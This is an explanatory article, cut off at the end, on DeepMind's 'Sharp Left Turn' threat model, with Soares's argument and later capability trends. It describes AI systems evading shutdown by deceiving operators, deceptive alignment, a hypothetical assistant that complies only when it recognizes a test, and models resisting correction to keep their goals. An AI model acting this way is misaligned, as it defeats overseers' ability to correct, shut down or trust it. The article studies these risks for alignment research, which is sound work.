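# The DeepMind alignment team's "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" (2022)

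## Soares's argument and why DeepMind researchers restated it

Members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" in 2022 as two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. A sharp left turn is a possible rapid gain in an AI's general capabilities during which the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described the idea under that name in June 2022. The DeepMind posts restate it as a threat model, an account of how a particular harm would come about that is specific enough to guide work against it.

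Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong wrote part 1, which appeared on 12 August. Part 2 followed on 25 November, with Rohin Shah in Phuong's place. Krakovna, who posts as Vika, collected both posts with the team's related work in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022). She was then a research scientist at DeepMind and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce technological risks to humanity. She later became a senior research scientist, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Kumar had already discussed one of the argument's central claims in his own post, *Will Capabilities Generalise More*, two weeks after Soares published.

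Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before turning to AI safety, according to Penguin's author page, *Nate Soares*. He became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, as he announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, and is now its president. The encyclopedia article *Nate Soares* credits him as co-author of the 2014 paper that introduced the term "AI alignment".

### Training, generalization and alignment

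A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, billions in a modern language model. These numbers start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how bad each output is, and then run gradient descent. This procedure works out which small change to each number would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats over an enormous set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks can reach the same low loss through different internal computations, and developers may be unable to tell which computations theirs uses.

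Generalization is good performance in domains the system was not trained or tuned for. The training distribution is the range of situations that training covers, and a system generalizes far when it performs well a long way outside that range. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system aligned or for checking that it is.

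A system's good conduct also has to generalize. Developers who reward a system for honesty in ten thousand test conversations learn how it behaves in conversations of that kind, but they can only hope it stays honest in situations they never tested. Soares argues that its skills will carry over to those situations but its good conduct will not.

### Capabilities that spread and goals that do not

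Soares begins *A central AI alignment problem* by predicting that a team will at some point build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that can threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The team will probably not have trained it for the tasks it does most skillfully. Similarly, humans reached the Moon even though natural selection had not favored skill at rocket engineering.

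Soares bases his forecast on the claim that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He argues that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about pooling and dividing bags of apples, so he expects almost any kind of training to push a system in the same direction. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a basin that things slide into from many starting points. As evidence, he points out that natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding or foresight.

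The well leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, which Soares calls a free parameter. Accurate beliefs about chemistry are as useful for making poisons as for making medicines, so pressure toward accurate beliefs does not favor one aim over the other. He argues that no similarly strong well draws a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

The last step in Soares's argument is that growing capability breaks any good habits a system learned in training. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, for example, so a trained willingness to accept shutdown interferes with its other goals. As the system reasons better, it overrides that habit, much as someone who learns arithmetic properly stops making old mistakes.

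Soares illustrates this with a fictional team, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulated environments and succeeds in getting it to pursue objectives that the operators state in English. The team teaches the AI to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, as practice for keeping its side effects small. It also finds that the AI learns to answer moral questions as readily as any others. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system takes the sharp left turn. The training that corrected its belief that bad situations are unlikely still works, because that belief was an error about the world and correcting it remains useful to a more capable system. The shutdown training stops working, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deceiving the operators if that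 helps.

Soares says two further problems follow from this one: pointing a capable AI at an objective its developers choose, and making it corrigible, meaning willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down. He borrows a test case that combines them from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. An AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability, copying a strawberry rather than some other object shows that the developers can direct the system, and stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible or very well aligned.

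### The evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on genes, including through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not have been motivated by concern for their genes, because they could not think about genes. Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness, but they did not start eating and mating for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone is eager to replace a love of good meals with calculations of reproductive success. On this account, general intelligence improves beliefs without changing motives.

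Soares draws on the same history to explain why he expects a sudden change. Some people tell him that a larger body, such as a government, will have a slightly weaker AI first and will use it to prevent any one system from taking control of the future. He answers that natural selection was a continuous process and still produced an abrupt jump in capability, since humans with machines far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual replies without rebutting them, for instance that selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, or that the real break was the invention of culture and nothing comparable remains to be invented. He also grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee trouble and adjust how they train an AI. Researchers still dispute how closely evolution resembles AI training, and Soares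 does not settle the question in the post.

A commenter under the post asked why an AI should not learn to think accurately well before it learns to pursue goals coherently, which would include avoiding shutdown, even if each ability has its own common structure. The commenter compared Soares's reasoning to an argument, made before the industrial revolution, that people who could harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter, because energy and matter are the same thing. The premise is true, but the conclusion is false because it takes an enormous amount of energy to create a little matter. Soares's post does not estimate a comparable rate for AI. If AI systems reach superhuman science long before they pursue goals coherently, developers would have time to use the science safely.

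### Self-improvement and falsifiability

Soares has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He does not mean recursive self-improvement, the older idea of an AI that rewrites itself to become smarter and then uses the gain to rewrite itself again, though he accepts that this could also cause a sharp left turn. Humans outstripped every other animal even though they can barely understand their own minds, let alone redesign them.

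Soares also responds to the objection that nobody could prove him wrong, since he expects alignment to look easy until the turn. He says he is naming in advance some results that should not count against him. For example, he thinks a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions is little evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he says only that he hopes to recognize those thresholds when he sees them. A full superintelligence that arrived without the turn would settle the question, but too late for the answer to be useful.

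This makes the idea falsifiable in principle but hard to test, because the one observation that could arrive in time has no stated threshold. Soares concedes much of this. He says that people who are skeptical now are liable to stay skeptical until it is too late, and he calls this an inconvenient property of his view.

Soares ends by asking researchers to find a way either to keep a system aligned through the turn or to align it afterwards. In a follow-up post, he reviewed various current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

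### The points from "AGI Ruin"

Soares's post did not stand alone. Ten days earlier, on 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, had listed 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities or better, to kill everyone. MIRI (2022) placed the two pieces side by side in a collection of its writing on alignment, and Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), describes Soares's post as an elaboration of something in Yudkowsky's. Five points from *AGI Ruin* bear directly on the sharp left turn. Part 1 of the DeepMind series cites points 4, 15, 22 and 23 as arguments for its claims, and point 21 states Soares's central thesis in nearly the same words:

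- Point 4: Humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere, the algorithms keep improving, and two years after the leading developer gains the power to destroy the world, five others will have it.
- Point 15: Capability gains will probably come fast and may break many of the conditions that alignment relied on at about the same time.
- Point 21: Reality corrects false beliefs by making predictions fail, but it does not correct a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere, so capabilities generalize further than alignment.
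- Point 22: General intelligence has a relatively simple core that training can find, and alignment has no such core.
- Point 23: Corrigibility runs against reasoning about consequences, because an agent that is switched off cannot achieve its aims, and MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it.

Points 21, 22 and 23 overlap heavily with Soares's attractor argument. In point 15, which is about timing, Yudkowsky notes that humans broke with reproductive fitness during a burst of technology that included contraception, not earlier, when they took up farming. That burst was very quick by evolution's standards. Point 4 gives a reason why people who saw the danger coming would not just stop, which Soares's argument needs and mostly leaves out.

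### Why the team wanted a restatement

Krakovna explained why the team restated the argument in *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, an interview that the podcast The Inside View released on 12 January 2023. She was speaking for herself and not for DeepMind. She said the original threat model "seems a bit vague". It sounded concerning, but the team was unsure what it claimed, and members found in discussion that they interpreted it differently. If a sharp left turn was likely enough, the team would want to direct more of its research toward getting through one, but it could not judge the likelihood while its members understood the event differently. Their restatement therefore separates the argument into claims about capabilities, alignment techniques and human intervention.

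She also found that Soares's argument pointed to human evolution without making clear how a sharp left turn would happen in an actual machine learning system. This criticism is slightly unfair, because his attractor well argument does not depend wholly on the analogy to evolution. But that argument does not specify what would change inside a network, at what stage of training or use it would change, or what anyone could measure beforehand.

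The team had surveyed its members on "AGI Ruin" and posted the results on the same day as part 1. The eight participants' comments were anonymous, and the organizers sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement so that readers could not follow one person's answers down the table.

Of the five points listed above, only point 23, on corrigibility, was among those that drew the most agreement. Points 4, 15, 21 and 22 were among the most disputed, as was point 13, which holds that many of the alignment problems of a superintelligence will not show up in weaker systems. The authors' colleagues therefore disagreed about much of what Part 1 set out as necessary for the sharp left turn argument.

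The comments show where they disagreed. On point 15, one respondent doubted that fast gains were likely but agreed that they would break things if they happened, and another said that fast gains need not be discontinuous. On point 22, one suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment, and another that some system might have alignment as an attractor, which would remove the asymmetry Soares relies on. On point 4, one thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might provide enough time. On point 12, which describes high intelligence as a drastic shift from anything seen in training, one respondent mostly disagreed, saying it relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me".

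These ratings are a poor guide to how worried the team was. Respondents gave each argument a single rating, but they often agreed with a statement while rejecting what Yudkowsky took it to imply about risk. In many such cases they answered "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The organizers acknowledged that two separate scores would have been better. One person chose "mostly agree" for point 14, which says that some problems appear only in fully dangerous settings, but called the claim "misleadingly true" because researchers could create analogous examples before the first attempt on which everything depends.

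## Part 1: three claims and the mechanisms behind them

Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, break the argument into three claims, plus two optional ones that raise the risk:

- Claim 1: Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system accomplishes impressive feats or scores highly on valuable metrics, and it also performs well in many new domains that its training did not optimize for, with no tuning for those domains.
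- Claim 1a (optional): Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): Capabilities generalize in a phase transition, meaning a jump over a short stretch of training or use, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked previously fail during this transition, so developers need techniques of a different kind.
- Claim 3: Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

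The authors include claim 1 because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it must have picked up the ability while training for other things. Krakovna said in an interview with The Inside View that the internet probably doesn't hold many effective takeover plans, so an AI would have to go beyond its data, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did with Move 37, which no human had thought of. She also thought it would be hard to remove a system's ability to find harmful creative solutions without removing its ability to find useful ones, such as a cure for cancer.

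Most of the supporting arguments come from "AGI Ruin". Claim 1 is based on point 22, about the core of general intelligence, which the DeepMind team speculates could be consequentialism (choosing actions by their expected results) or just "doing things for reasons". Claim 1a uses the idea from point 15 that gains from intelligence are highly correlated across domains. Claim 2 is based on points 22 and 23, and claim 3 on point 4, about the difficulty of not building AGI.

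"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" supports its claims unevenly. It gives mechanisms for claim 1b but no argument that a jump is likely. Its argument for claim 3 covers only half of the claim, since people who cannot stop AGI from arriving might still manage to align it. It does describe two ways intervention could fail. People may not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they may notice it but not make enough progress on alignment in time.

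For claim 2, "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" suggests that a new version of an AI may get its capability from new mechanisms, or may reach a qualitatively higher level by scaling up the same ones. For example, developers who supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out can no longer do so if the next version reasons without writing it down.

### Whether humans already prove claim 1

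A commenter asked whether humans are an existence proof of claim 1, which would make the idea of a core unnecessary. The authors replied that the human case does support the possibility of building such a machine, but that they meant the stronger claim that developers are likely to find and build such a design. They conceded that claim 1 could be worded more clearly. The core would explain both why humans have these capabilities and why the first AGI might.

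Another commenter denied that humans meet the definition. People who learn to crawl on hardwood floors can crawl on carpet, but people who learn to hunt fly larvae need more training before they can hunt big game. Whether humans meet the definition depends on what counts as a new domain and as tuning. For example, engineers reached the Moon only after years of study, so humans generalize far in the post's sense only if that study counts as something a general learner does for itself rather than as tuning. The mechanisms in part 1 fit the view that such study is not tuning, because most involve a system that keeps learning or reasoning outside its original training.

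### Kumar's arguments on both sides

Part 1 cites Kumar's "Will Capabilities Generalise More?" for claims 1 and 2. It collects nine arguments that capabilities will generalize further than alignment and seven that they will not. Several of the nine restate arguments by Soares and Yudkowsky. The disagreement is mainly about simplicity, feedback, cost and the likelihood of jumps.

The pessimists conclude from Yudkowsky's point 22 that training that favors simple solutions will find intelligence before alignment. They add that the laws governing the world are simpler than human values. The reply is that an aligned system needs only a pointer to human values, not a full description of them. Kumar's example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for writing summaries. This shows that pointing a capable model at a task can be cheap,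 but not that the model will stay pointed at it in untested situations, which is the issue in claim 2.

The optimists reply to Yudkowsky's point 21, on feedback, that developers also train models on people's preferences, put great effort into examples of safe behavior, and will be able to use AI to produce more of them. One commenter objected that a model can earn high ratings by deceiving the people who rate it. Another added that developers fix the problems they notice, but people often cannot tell where something went wrong, even in hindsight, so every round of fixes relies on the same flawed judgment. A third answered that feedback shapes how a model thinks without necessarily making it pursue high ratings, so penalties for lying could simply make it honest. After an in-person discussion, this commenter agreed that developers cannot solve alignment by watching behavior and adjusting unless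 they have substantial theory to interpret what they see.

Kumar also lists economic reasons for pessimism, such as improving capabilities being more profitable than improving alignment. He adds what he calls weak evidence from demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its training was not meant to teach. There are also reasons for optimism. Fine-tuning on human instructions has already improved alignment by building on capabilities. Developers might also use capable models to help with supervision, for example by having two of them debate before a human judge. Some valuable systems, such as one that designs chips, may not need to pursue goals in the wider world.

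The disagreement over sudden jumps in capability connects the claims most directly. If progress in general reasoning causes a jump in bioengineering skill, the pessimists expect a jump in the ability to understand and deceive the training process at about the same time. Claim 2 would then follow from claims 1a and 1b. The optimists expect companies to optimize so hard for every profitable domain that no large jump remains, which would let developers refine each technique on slightly weaker systems first.

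### Cognitive work outside the training process

All the mechanisms for claim 1 involve learning or reasoning outside the process that trains the system. The analogy is to human culture, which changes outside genetic evolution and much faster. This matters for alignment because developers make many of their corrections through gradient descent during training.

The authors take four mechanisms from Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a research group, who had listed them in a reply to Soares:

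- Internal search: while it runs, the network looks for hypotheses that fit the data or for policies that work well.
- Internal selection: patterns of thought that gain influence inside the network come to dominate its behavior, although the AI never predicted that they would work.
- Reasoning about how to think: the AI chooses its own mental steps by their expected results.
- Subagents: the AI sets other systems to work. Christiano's own version is broader and covers any new algorithm the AI deploys that brings alignment risks of its own.

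Christiano thought that some of these were real problems but none was a deal-breaker, and that aligning a search inside a network looks much like aligning gradient descent outside it. The inner search is harder to align because developers cannot work on it directly and must rely on training to produce an aligned one.

"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" adds that an AI could find a way to improve itself faster than gradient descent does, for instance by writing documents to itself or searching for prompts that make it perform better. Gradient descent could also find a general meta-learning algorithm, a procedure for learning how to learn. It would replace a collection of domain-specific tricks and greatly speed up learning.

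The last mechanism is a sharp increase in sequential reasoning, the number of steps of thought that can build on one another. Developers might give a model memory, allowing its knowledge to grow to a critical point. They might also try to restrict its memory and fail. For example, a model that forgets each conversation could still find its own earlier advice in the emails it reads the next day. Or some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step, might let the model think faster, so that the computation that used to produce one subjective day of thought now produces a week's worth.

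### Capability overhang

To explain why these gains would come suddenly (claim 1b), "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" proposes a capability overhang, in which a system improves steadily at many skills but one missing skill or input limits its performance in many domains. In an invented example, a system's score in each domain is the lower of its specialized skill there and its general planning skill. With specialized skills of 60, 70 and 80 and a planning skill of 10, it scores 10 in all three domains, and further specialized progress would not show up in its scores. If planning rises to 75, the scores become 60, 70 and 75. The gain in one skill produces a jump in every domain at once, so claims 1a and 1b both hold in this example.

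The authors suggest three triggers, one of which is situational awareness. This is a model's knowledge of what it is and how its training and deployment work, which it can use to plan.

Another mechanism resembles few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into a model's input. The model has already gained the ability through general training, and the right situation brings it out. This doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an alignment technique that works by changing them cannot intervene as it happens.

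The remaining trigger is a more effective way to use low-quality data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public model recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. But the gains from data came from people collecting and filtering text over six years, not from a model suddenly learning to use poor text well.

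### An assistant with a lasting memory

A hypothetical case shows how the claims work together. A company trains an office assistant that forgets everything after each conversation. Testers interrupt it during a thousand tasks, and it stops every time. The company then gives it a notes file that carries over from day to day. For months the notes contain little besides clients' names. Then the assistant works out a good method for running small experiments and recording the results, and within a week it uses the method to become expert in finance, persuasion and computer security. It also records which interruptions turned out to be tests. It now stops only when it recognizes a test, so the company sees only good test results. All five claims are true in this example, and the table changes them one at a time.

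| Claim that no longer holds | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, far generalization | The notes help only with office work | The assistant is unreliable, but the harm it can do is small |
| 1a, all at once | Security skill arrives a year before the others | The danger depends on which skill comes first and whether it serves as a warning |
| 1b, a jump | The skills grow over two years | The danger remains if the company has no better test by then |
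| 2, failing techniques | The assistant still stops whenever anyone asks | The company has a very capable assistant that it can switch off |
| 3, no intervention | An engineer reads the notes in time and deletes the file | The company has had an incident and can change its methods |

The catastrophe requires claims 1, 2 and 3 to all be true. It does not require capabilities to jump suddenly or to improve in different domains at the same time, but both make it more likely, because they leave the company less time and fewer partial failures to learn from.

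### How much depends on speed

Part 1, from August, treats the jump in capabilities as optional, but Part 2, from November, opens by defining a sharp left turn as a possible *rapid* increase in capabilities. In the interview, Krakovna also described the first claim as a rapid phase transition, in contrast to gradual improvement in which a system always resembles its previous version.

Smooth progress is direct evidence against a sharp left turn on the narrow reading, but not on the broad one, which includes even a slow spread of capabilities that eventually defeats every known alignment technique. Part 1 allows for the broad reading, but its wording leans toward the narrow one, since claims 2 and 3 both refer to "this transition". If capabilities grow gradually, it is unclear when the transition begins, and claim 2 needs some other reason why techniques would fail together rather than one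 by one, with time for repairs in between.

### Gradual and sudden gains since 2022

Two of the mechanisms are now standard engineering practice. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and coding agents keep notes in files that they reread in later sessions. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that much of the field's attention in 2025 and 2026 went to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, and to the software that surrounds a model. Developers added these abilities deliberately, but notes written during use still do what part 1 describes, since they let a system build on earlier work without any change to the network. Their spread makes this part of claim 1 more plausible and leaves claim 2 open.

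Step-by-step reasoning did bring large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and identified reasoning models as the cause.

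METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length means the time human testers needed. This "time horizon" had been doubling every four months. In November 2026, METR extended the work to longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An exponential trend can be extremely fast without containing a jump. The doubling time also seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic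 error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The same update bears on claim 1a, because models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Capabilities in different domains have not all advanced together, but this is a weak test of the claim. The unevenness arose partly because developers concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and claim 1a is about abilities that spread without such training.

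The most striking sign of a break comes from OpenAI's pretraining data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's own measurements of log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. To compute it, as Raschka explains, one looks up the probability a model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

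loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

In METR's analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on code from its own codebase. Lower loss means better prediction. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The geometric mean probability that a model gave to the correct next item grew by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second.

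Researchers disagree about what caused the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break coincides with a model that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power that was already available. The user does not claim to know this happened, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on. This explanation involves an overhang of ideas and hardware at a company, whereas part 1 concerns an overhang of skills inside a model.

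Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 show that capability can rise sharply while loss stays nearly flat. In 2026, loss broke its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesized in December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

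Progress looks less sudden when the companies are considered separately. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of progress on one of these indexes roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, with nearly straight lines before and after each change. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same one-time speed-up at different dates. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) instead interprets METR's data on Anthropic as a substantial jump with the larger Mythos family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

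Even that jump would be between one family of models and the next. All these trend lines compare different models by date, so a steeper line means each new model improves more on the last, or new models arrive more often. Claim 1b also covers a jump within a single model, during its training or after its release, which a chart with one point per model cannot show. To detect it, developers would have to test the same model at short intervals during training, or test a finished model before and after it gains something like a lasting memory. Fast progress across models still matters for claim 3, because it gives people less time to repair a failing technique before the next model arrives.

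## Part 2: finding an aligned model first and relying on it to stay aligned

Part 2 assumes that a sharp left turn will happen and describes a two-step plan for keeping an AI aligned through it. Developers first use alignment techniques to find a goal-aligned model, meaning one that has beneficial goals and can reason about them. The model then preserves those goals as its capabilities grow, with some help from people.

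"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" concludes that arguments for claim 2, that alignment techniques will fail during the transition, do not show that the plan fails. Suppose every tool for inspecting a model stops working when its capabilities jump. Developers who need those tools to steer the model through the jump will lose control of it. But if the model already wants to keep good goals and is able to, they can do without the tools for a while. The techniques have to work earlier, on a weaker model.

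### Step 1: searching for a goal-aligned model

A goal-aligned model needs goal-directedness toward beneficial goals and the situational awareness to reason about them. "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" uses "goal-directedness" in a weak sense that fits humans, who act toward goals but have inconsistent preferences.

The goals have to come first. A model with bad goals that learns it is in training has a reason to behave well, because developers would change it if it behaved badly. This is deceptive alignment, and it makes good behavior nearly worthless as evidence. A model that already has good goals when it learns the same fact has no such reason to pretend. The authors therefore propose a search with four branches:

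- If developers detect situational awareness without goal-directedness, they restart the search.
- If they detect undesirable goals or early signs of deceptive alignment, they restart.
- If they detect an approaching jump in capabilities and the model is not goal-aligned, they restart.
- If they detect beneficial goals without situational awareness, they train the model to become situationally aware.

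Every branch begins with detecting something inside a model, and the post lists five lines of research that could help. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Research on abstraction studies how systems form concepts, and selection theorems describe which kinds of agents a process such as training tends to produce. The fifth line of research studies sudden capability gains.

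| Technique | What it contributes to the search | Weakness the post names |
|---|---|---|
| ELK | Shows whether the model believes it is in training, and what goals it believes it has | None at this step |
| Interpretability | Catches early signs of deceptive alignment; more advanced tools might redirect a model to a better goal without a restart | Current methods are low-level and may not reveal complex goals and beliefs |
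| Research on abstraction | Helps determine whether the goals a model has learned are beneficial | None |
| Selection theorems | Steer the search away from models with undesirable goals | None |
| Prediction of capability jumps | Lets developers hold off a jump until they have a goal-aligned model | Does not tell when the jump will come or whether the model will be aligned; restarting on a prediction may discard goal-aligned models |

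"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" also gives reasons why the whole search could fail. Deceptively aligned models may far outnumber goal-aligned ones, and training may favor the misaligned kind. According to the paper, a bias in training would make the search harder but would not explain why a particular technique fails. Developers might also skip the procedure because it costs too much. Each restart throws away training they have paid for, while competitors continue with theirs.

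An invented example shows how much the rarity of goal-aligned models matters. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is goal-aligned, and developers have a test that 95% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned models pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are aligned and 95 of them pass. The other 9,900 are misaligned and 495 of them pass. Of the 590 models that pass, only 95 are aligned:

P(aligned, given a pass) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

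If developers restarted training until a model passed, they would need about 17 attempts on average, and the model that passed would still have only a 16% chance of being aligned. That chance could be lower if they adjusted the training after each failure, because they might end up teaching models to pass the test.

A second test of the same quality would raise the figure to about 78% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Deceptive models make that unlikely, because a model that passed the first test by recognizing it as a test will probably recognize the second one too. Making aligned models more common also helps. If better training methods produced 1 aligned candidate in 10, the original test alone would give about 68%. Selection theorems could help make aligned models more common, which is probably as useful as having a better detector.

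### Step 2: the model preserves its goals

The plan now relies on the model both wanting to keep its goals and being able to. AI safety researchers have long argued that it would want to, because an agent will usually get more of whatever it wants if its future self wants the same thing. For example, an agent that wants to cure diseases expects fewer cures if something turns it into one that wants to win at chess, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

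The same argument applies to bad goals. In the invented example, 84% of the models that pass the test would also try to preserve their goals and would resist developers' later attempts to correct them. Step 2 therefore makes mistakes in step 1 harder to fix. "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" does not discuss this problem, though it is the conflict with corrigibility that Yudkowsky and Soares had described.

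It is less clear whether the model could keep its goals. The DeepMind team offers an analogy with humans, whose values survived the development of language and writing, but doubts it because people may not have preserved those values deliberately. Evolution may have continued to favor caring about relationships and social status, for example. An AI could not rely on a similar external process to preserve its goals.

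*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, an earlier post that part 2 links to, makes the analogy with more confidence. It argues that humans' own values survived the human sharp left turn, even though evolution's "goal" of genetic fitness did not. It even presents such a turn as an advantage, because developers would only need to align a system slightly smarter than people, which would then protect its own goals. Without the turn, they would have to keep a system's goals on track at every level of intelligence.

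A commenter there objected that people from 500 years ago would have made a mess of the galaxy by modern standards, and that modern people would make a mess of it by theirs. The commenter said defenders of the analogy point to love and laughter because those values lasted. Another replied that people from the past would probably agree with us after enough reflection. The dispute matters to the plan because an AI that is only as good as humanity at keeping its values could drift as far as humanity has, and much faster. Humans also cannot rewrite their own brains, which may be part of why they have not drifted further.

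### Reflecting on goals before planning well

"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" says a key question is whether a model can reflect on its goals before its other capabilities generalize. Claim 1a holds that capabilities in different domains all generalize at once. If reflection on goals were one of those capabilities, the plan would fail, because the model would learn how to protect its goals only during the generalization that threatens them.

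The DeepMind team thinks some ability to reflect on goals will probably come before general planning ability, because predicting how your goals could change is easier than achieving them. Many people who are bad at planning can still foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. Large language models in 2022 could also discuss goals when prompted, despite having little general planning ability. The team expects that a model that foresaw a sharp left turn corrupting its goals would choose not to go through one, and that it could do this by avoiding new internal algorithms or ways of thinking that might lead there.

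The Las Vegas example is weaker than it looks because people can predict what gambling does from seeing it happen to others. A model facing a new way of thinking has no earlier cases to learn from, and it would have to predict the effects of thoughts it cannot yet have. If the jump comes from outside the model, through gradient descent, the model could avoid it only by interfering with its own training.

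### Christiano's suggestions

Part 2 quotes Christiano, who says that how a model might stay aligned depends on which mechanism produces the jump. For internal search and internal selection, two of the mechanisms from part 1, he says developers need to use ELK to ensure that gradient descent teaches the model to align those processes itself. If the model instead chooses its own mental steps or designs new algorithms, he hopes that an aligned model will simply try to think in an aligned way.

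Such a model could still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build an AI that wants something else. Christiano compares the model's position to that of future humans who face their own alignment problems. Those humans may solve the problems or adopt policies to contain them, and the present generation's job is to prepare them well.

His first suggestion limits how much developers can leave to the model. For internal search, he relies on ELK to get the model's alignment work started, so ELK has to work at least until the model has learned to align its search. "Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" acknowledges the risk when it lists ways people could fail the model. Developers may be unable to tell whether the model has learned to do this, or may not communicate with it well enough to help.

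### How exact the goals have to be

A small error in the preserved goals matters most if the sharp left turn produces an expected utility maximizer, an agent with fully consistent preferences that always picks the action with the best expected result. Such an agent gives each outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and chooses the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

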